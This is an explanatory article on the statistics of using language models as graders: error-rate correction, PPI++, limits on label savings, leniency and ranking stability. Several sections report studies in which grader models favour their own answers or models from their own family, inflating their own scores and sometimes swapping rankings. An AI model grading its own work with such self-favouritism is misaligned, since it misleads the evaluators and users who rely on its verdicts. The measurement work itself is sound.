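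*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a small bias to gain precision. It estimates the base rate and both error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range that the labelled items make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that also grouped items by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. However, if the assumed range is wrong and doesn't widen, grading more items won't remove the bias.

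### What has to stay the same

PPI's advantage depends on the labelled items being a random sample of the set under test. Suppose an evaluator calibrates B on the set with 60% acceptable items and then grades a set with 90% acceptable items. B passes 83% of the new set. Subtracting the old average error of 2 points gives 81%, and PPI++ gives 72.5% because it relies more on the old labels. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70 = 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that kept the true rate at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set.

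| | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| What must match between labelled and graded items | The grader's two error rates | The mix of items and the grader's errors on them |
| Labels needed | Enough of each kind; reusable for a new system if the error rates hold | A random sample from each system under test |
| With a weak grader | The interval becomes extremely wide | The estimate falls back on the labels |

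PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the evaluator has a fresh random sample of labels. Rogan–Gladen is for cases where the labels come from an older set or the evaluator chose them by type.

### Reusing error rates for new systems

Reuse is attractive because new models appear faster than people can label their outputs. Jain and colleagues designed their regression for this situation. It applies the equation behind Rogan–Gladen to many graders and many systems at once:

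share of system i's feedback that grader j passes = gᵢ × tⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × fⱼ

Here gᵢ is the true share of valid feedback from system i, and tⱼ and fⱼ are grader j's error rates, which the method assumes are the same for every system. Fourteen systems and 14 graders give 196 pass rates to estimate 42 unknowns. The method searches for the values that best reproduce the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. The penalty is heaviest for the rate at which graders catch invalid feedback. To assess a new system, the evaluator runs the graders on its outputs and repeats the search without new labels.

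Without any labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. Pass rates alone can't determine the true rates. If a grader passes 62% of one system's outputs and 83% of another's, B's error rates imply true rates of 60% and 90%, but a perfect grader would imply 62% and 83%, and both fit the observed pass rates equally well. Adding graders doesn't help if the evaluator uses only their pass rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, call the assumption of equal error rates "strong constancy". They prove that this assumption is enough to rank systems correctly without labels if the verdicts are pass/fail and the graders do better than chance. It isn't enough to recover the true rates, and with three or more grades it doesn't guarantee even the correct ranking.

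With one labelled system, Jain and colleagues' regression matched their best voting rule, and with five its reported largest error was 1.2 points. Only six systems had labels, so calibrating on five left one to test, and the 1.2 points is the average error over the six ways of choosing it. The veto's 2.8 points was the worst of six errors, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the regression's advantage. The six systems were also similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid, so guessing that each was as good as the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halved that error, using about 5,000 labelled pieces of feedback.

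Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a grader's error rates could vary with the type of mistake or the system that made it. Suppose 60% of a new system's outputs are also acceptable, but its faults are subtler, so B's false-pass rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35. B now passes 68% of the new system's outputs. Correcting with the old rate gives (0.68 − 0.20)/0.70 = 68.6%, which is further from the true 60% than the raw 68%. Correcting with the new rate gives (0.68 − 0.35)/0.55 = 60%.

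*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found larger shifts than this in real data. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. In biology, Mistral Large had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead, using Mistral Large's verdicts:

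| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing error rates more than doubled the mistake, and the interval still excluded zero. The PPI++ estimate was in the right direction, but its interval also did not contain the true lead.

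Measuring J separately for each system first, as the paper recommends, would have given a clear warning in biology. But a shared correction can mislead even when the measurements show no clear difference. In maths, the gap between the two values of J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points when the models were practically equal. Checking J for each system also requires labels for each system, which offsets part of the saving from reusing one correction.

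### How many labels can a grader save?

If the evaluator labels a fresh random sample for every system, there is a limit to what the grader can contribute. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the reference labels. The limit holds even if the grader judges an unlimited number of items. It is 1.5 for A, 2.0 for B and 3.6 for the majority of A, B and C.

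They then show that a grader that is right no more often than the system it judges has a ρ² of at most one half, so it can at best halve the number of labels needed. Suppose 90% of a system's outputs are acceptable and grader B judges 89% of all outputs correctly. Of 1,000 outputs, B fails 90 good ones and 80 bad ones, so most of its fails are mistakes. With B's verdicts, 100 labels then give about the same precision as 145 labels alone.

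A grader's high agreement with people doesn't ensure that it reduces the number of human labels needed. If 90% of the outputs are acceptable, a grader that passes 90% of them at random is right 82% of the time and gives the correct pass rate on average, but its verdicts don't reduce that number.

In experiments with models from 2024, the savings factor was usually below the limit of two. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, it was always below two. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but it still didn't exceed two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

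The age of those models doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on how the grader compares with the system it judges. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to four, and it rises further if the grader makes even fewer. A grader can have this advantage when a strong model grades a cheaper one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Reusing error rates from other systems also avoids the limit, but only by assuming that those rates haven't changed. The proof doesn't cover Shen and colleagues' method because that method allows some bias.

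### Individual verdicts stay the same

Correcting a pass rate doesn't change any verdict. After the correction, A's estimate is 60%, but A has still passed 200 of the 400 unacceptable items, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. At most, it gives all items with the same verdict the same probability of being acceptable, which is 75% for those A passed and 6% for those A failed.

A small bias can hide many wrong verdicts in the same way. In the study of AI recommenders, the grader made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for reporting how often the recommenders invent items, but all 24 mistakes would affect a shop that used the verdicts to filter its recommendations.

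## When does leniency change a ranking or a decision?

If a grader is equally lenient toward every system, its leniency doesn't change which system ranks higher, though it makes the difference between systems harder to detect. Leniency that favours one system can reverse the order. Even equal leniency can change a decision when someone compares the pass rate with a fixed threshold or uses it to estimate how often something rare happens.

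### Equal leniency toward every system

Suppose 60% of system A's outputs and 50% of system B's are acceptable, and a grader has the same error rates on both systems. False passes raise both systems' pass rates. The measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by the grader's discrimination, which is its pass rate on acceptable outputs minus its pass rate on unacceptable ones. System A stays ahead as long as the discrimination is above zero.

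The last column below shows how many outputs an evaluator needs from each system for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, if the two samples are independent:

| Grader | Pass rate, 60% system | Pass rate, 50% system | Gap in points | Outputs needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 60% | 50% | 10 | 385 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 62.8% | 54.4% | 8.4 | 540 |
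| B | 62% | 55% | 7.0 | 775 |
| C (strict) | 44% | 37.5% | 6.5 | 890 |
| A (lenient) | 78.8% | 74% | 4.8 | 1,220 |

The number of outputs needed grows roughly with one over the square of the discrimination. Dividing A's gap by 0.48 recovers the true 10 points, but it magnifies the sampling error by the same factor, so the correction doesn't reduce that number.

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues showed that LLM graders could agree with people on more than 90% of quiz answers and still be more than 10 points off in a model's overall score. Yet most of the graders ranked the nine models much as people did. Mistral 7B agreed with people far less often than GPT-4 Turbo, but its ranking correlated 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether a reference answer appeared in the response reached 0.99. They compare such a grader to a very strict teacher, who gives everyone low marks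 but may still rank the class correctly.

The nine models ranged from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so ranking them was fairly easy. The graders had more trouble ordering the weaker models. One grader, Gemma 2B, scored some models above their human scores and others far below, so its leniency varied from model to model.

### Leniency that depends on the system

Suppose grader B's false-pass rate is 0.20 for the better system but 0.50 for the worse one, perhaps because the worse system's style hides its faults. The better system still scores 62%, but the worse one now scores 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 70%. The order reverses once B's false-pass rate for the worse system exceeds 0.34. Grading more outputs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

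In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured such differences on criteria that a program can check. They divided each grader's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated models. When 12 models judged whether code would pass each test in a set, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 6 for gpt-oss-120B, but much closer to 1 for most of the others. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests, so its ratio compares two small error rates. It may also have misread some problems in the same way when writing the code and when judging it, which would be a shared mistake rather than favouritism, though either would raise its own score. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two models.

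A ratio of 1.5 would raise B's false-pass rate for the second system from 0.20 to 0.30. That system would then score 60%, and the better system would still lead, by two points instead of seven. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five models did. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded themselves more strictly. A panel vote reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but didn't remove it.

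A grader can be strict overall and still favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model score and rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did. It still ranked them 2.2 places higher than the others did, because it was even stricter with the other models' answers.

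All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. Longer answers also ranked higher, with a doubling in length adding 1.31 places on average, even after accounting for which model wrote the answer.

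Averaging over all eight graders dilutes these preferences, but they can still change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth overall, with an average rank of 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifth, with 4.39. Without each model's ranking of its own answers, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, and the two would swap places. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which order is right.

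Awuni and colleagues compared how much graders favoured models from their own family with the gaps between models on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The average advantage was 6.7 percentage points, while the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.09 points. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they suggest that a grader from the same family as one of two closely ranked models could decide which ranks higher.

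In a head-to-head comparison, a grader can be lenient only by favouring one answer over the other. Chen and colleagues found that a grader's error rates varied with the pair of models it compared. GPT-4o-mini had a discrimination of 0.43 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.14 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. People preferred Claude's answer to Qwen's 45% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini's estimated error rates imply that it would prefer Claude's about 62% of the time. These estimates are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 human labels, but the bias is clear because the uncorrected confidence intervals for the Claude–Qwen pair almost never contained the true rate.

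### How often does a different grader change the ranking?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with a vote from the person who asked the question. Five models judged every comparison with the answers in both orders, and Han and Kim turned the results into rankings of nine systems.

They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways. The share of pairs in a different order is (1 − tau)/2. The last column below covers the 23 pairs for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner:

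| Grader | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in a different order, of 36 | Right when the grader found a significant winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

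Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The two larger Claude models matched the human ranking less well than the smaller Haiku. Their verdicts were not necessarily worse, because the human ranking reflected the taste of Chatbot Arena's users. With only nine systems, random errors could also have produced any of these tau values. But some of the disagreement was systematic. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than the human voters did, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

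More verdicts helped only when the grader's preferences matched those of the voters. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the same winner as the full set of human votes on 22 of the 23 pairs. On eight pairs, it took samples of 50 or more human votes to match the full set reliably, so these two graders were less noisy than individual voters. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably match the human result on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair).

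Evaluators without human labels often repeat a comparison with a grader from another company. Han and Kim tried this with the three cheaper graders. Conclusions from a single grader were right 80% of the time on average, and conclusions shared by two graders were right 90% of the time. The whole gain came from filtering out GPT-6 Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong on one, so checking one grader against the other added nothing. Each of them shared a conclusion with Luna on only 8 of the 23 pairs.

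The benchmark can matter as much as the grader. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the rankings from four graders agreed more on AlpacaEval (tau of 0.87 to 0.96) than on Arena-Hard (0.42 to 0.87). Switching between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model reordered about 18% to 29% of the pairs on Arena-Hard, though some answers had been cut short, which may have affected the result. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five models. Three of them came first on MT-Bench depending on the grader, while on MindEval all but the weakest grader ranked the same model first.

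Rankings were more stable in other tests. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, changing the grader had little effect on how the models compared, relative to the variation between repeated runs, and there was no strong sign that graders favoured models from their own families. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests how well models personalise their answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored most of the 11 models lower than GPT-5.4-mini did. The two graders' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 on the main measure and 0.66 on a second that covered only answerable questions. The main measure also included unanswerable questions, which were scored by a keyword check instead of the graders, and this may explain some of its stability.

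Sunkavalli also found no reversal in a ranking beyond what chance could produce after adjusting for strictness, but the test ranked the 12 graders by their agreement with human marks, rather than ranking the essays or the systems under test. Sunkavalli estimated each grader's offset on half of the essays and subtracted it from the marks on the other half. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of graders changed order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in weighted kappa. Chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the test would have missed any real reversal smaller than that. The result is mild reassurance for someone choosing a grader by its agreement with people, but it isn't evidence about whether a grader's leniency can reorder the systems it judges.

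### Rankings that estimate each grader's reliability

Rankings from head-to-head comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score s and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability γ for each grader:

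probability that grader k prefers system i to system j = σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

As in Ahn's AGORA, σ turns any number into a probability, and a grader with reliability near zero has little influence. The method estimates the scores and reliabilities together, without human labels.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a pool of six weaker graders and two stronger ones. Compared with equal weights, it raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference was the method's own ranking from all the available data, which favors the method. In a fairer test, which used human votes from Chatbot Arena on 20 early chatbots, the correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996, and GPT-4 moved from third place to first.

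The paper also reports that weighting makes the confidence intervals 5.4% narrower on the Chatbot Arena data, but the weighted scores cover a smaller range (−0.58 to 0.73) than the unweighted ones (−0.82 to 1.11). Relative to that range, the weighted intervals are wider. The simulations are better evidence for the method. When graders differed in reliability, equal weights biased the scores, and more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

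The reliability γ plays much the same role as discrimination, so the method deals mainly with graders that blur the differences between systems. It has no term for a grader that favours one system. Like other methods that set weights without labels, it can also mistake the graders' shared preference for reliability. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how well a grader follows the estimated ranking, not whether the grader is right.

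### Fixed bars

Suppose a company approves any system with a pass rate of at least 70%. Grader A would admit both the 60% system and the 50% system, while B would admit neither. The same bar demands very different quality from a system depending on the grader:

| Grader | True share of acceptable outputs needed for a 70% pass rate | Pass rate of a system with 70% acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
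| A (lenient) | 41.7% | 83.6% |
| B | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| C (strict) | 100% | 50.5% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 68.6% | 71.2% |

Under C, only a flawless system would reach 70%. An evaluator who changes graders therefore has to either adjust the bar using the new grader's error rates or correct the pass rate before applying the bar.

Pass marks for individual items have the same problem. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and used one trained person's marks as the reference. Depending on the model, between 11% and 86% of all the essays in the set (median 66%) passed by that person's marks but failed by the uncorrected model's. When a second trained person's marks replaced the model's, the figure was 4%.

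The wording of a rubric can also change whether a system passes, even when the rubric's meaning stays the same. Besides switching between strict and lenient rubrics, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested rewrites that three people had certified as equivalent, such as moving the exceptions to the front. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt was run again. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a pass rate, but a shift of a few points is enough to change the result for a system close to the pass threshold. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes.

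### Rare events

When a fault is rare, even a very good grader can greatly overstate how common it is. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are harmful, and a grader catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 95 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Two in three of its flags are false alarms, even though its discrimination is 0.93, far above that of A, B or C.

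Real changes are also hard to distinguish from a change of grader. If the harmful share doubled to 2%, the reported rate would rise from 2.9% to 3.9%. Switching to a slightly stricter grader that flags 3% of harmless outputs would also raise it to 3.9%, even if the system had not changed.

Correcting the rate requires a very precise estimate of how often the grader flags harmless outputs. With 500 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error of that 2% is about 0.6 points, more than half the rate the evaluator wants to measure. It may be easier to have a person check everything the grader flags. In this example, the person would review 293 outputs instead of 10,000 and confirm 95 of the 100 harmful ones.

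A panel can also help if its members raise false alarms on different outputs. With a majority vote of three such graders whose errors are independent, the reported rate would be 1.1%. If the graders tend to flag the same harmless outputs, such as medical questions that mention overdoses, the rate would stay closer to 2.9%.
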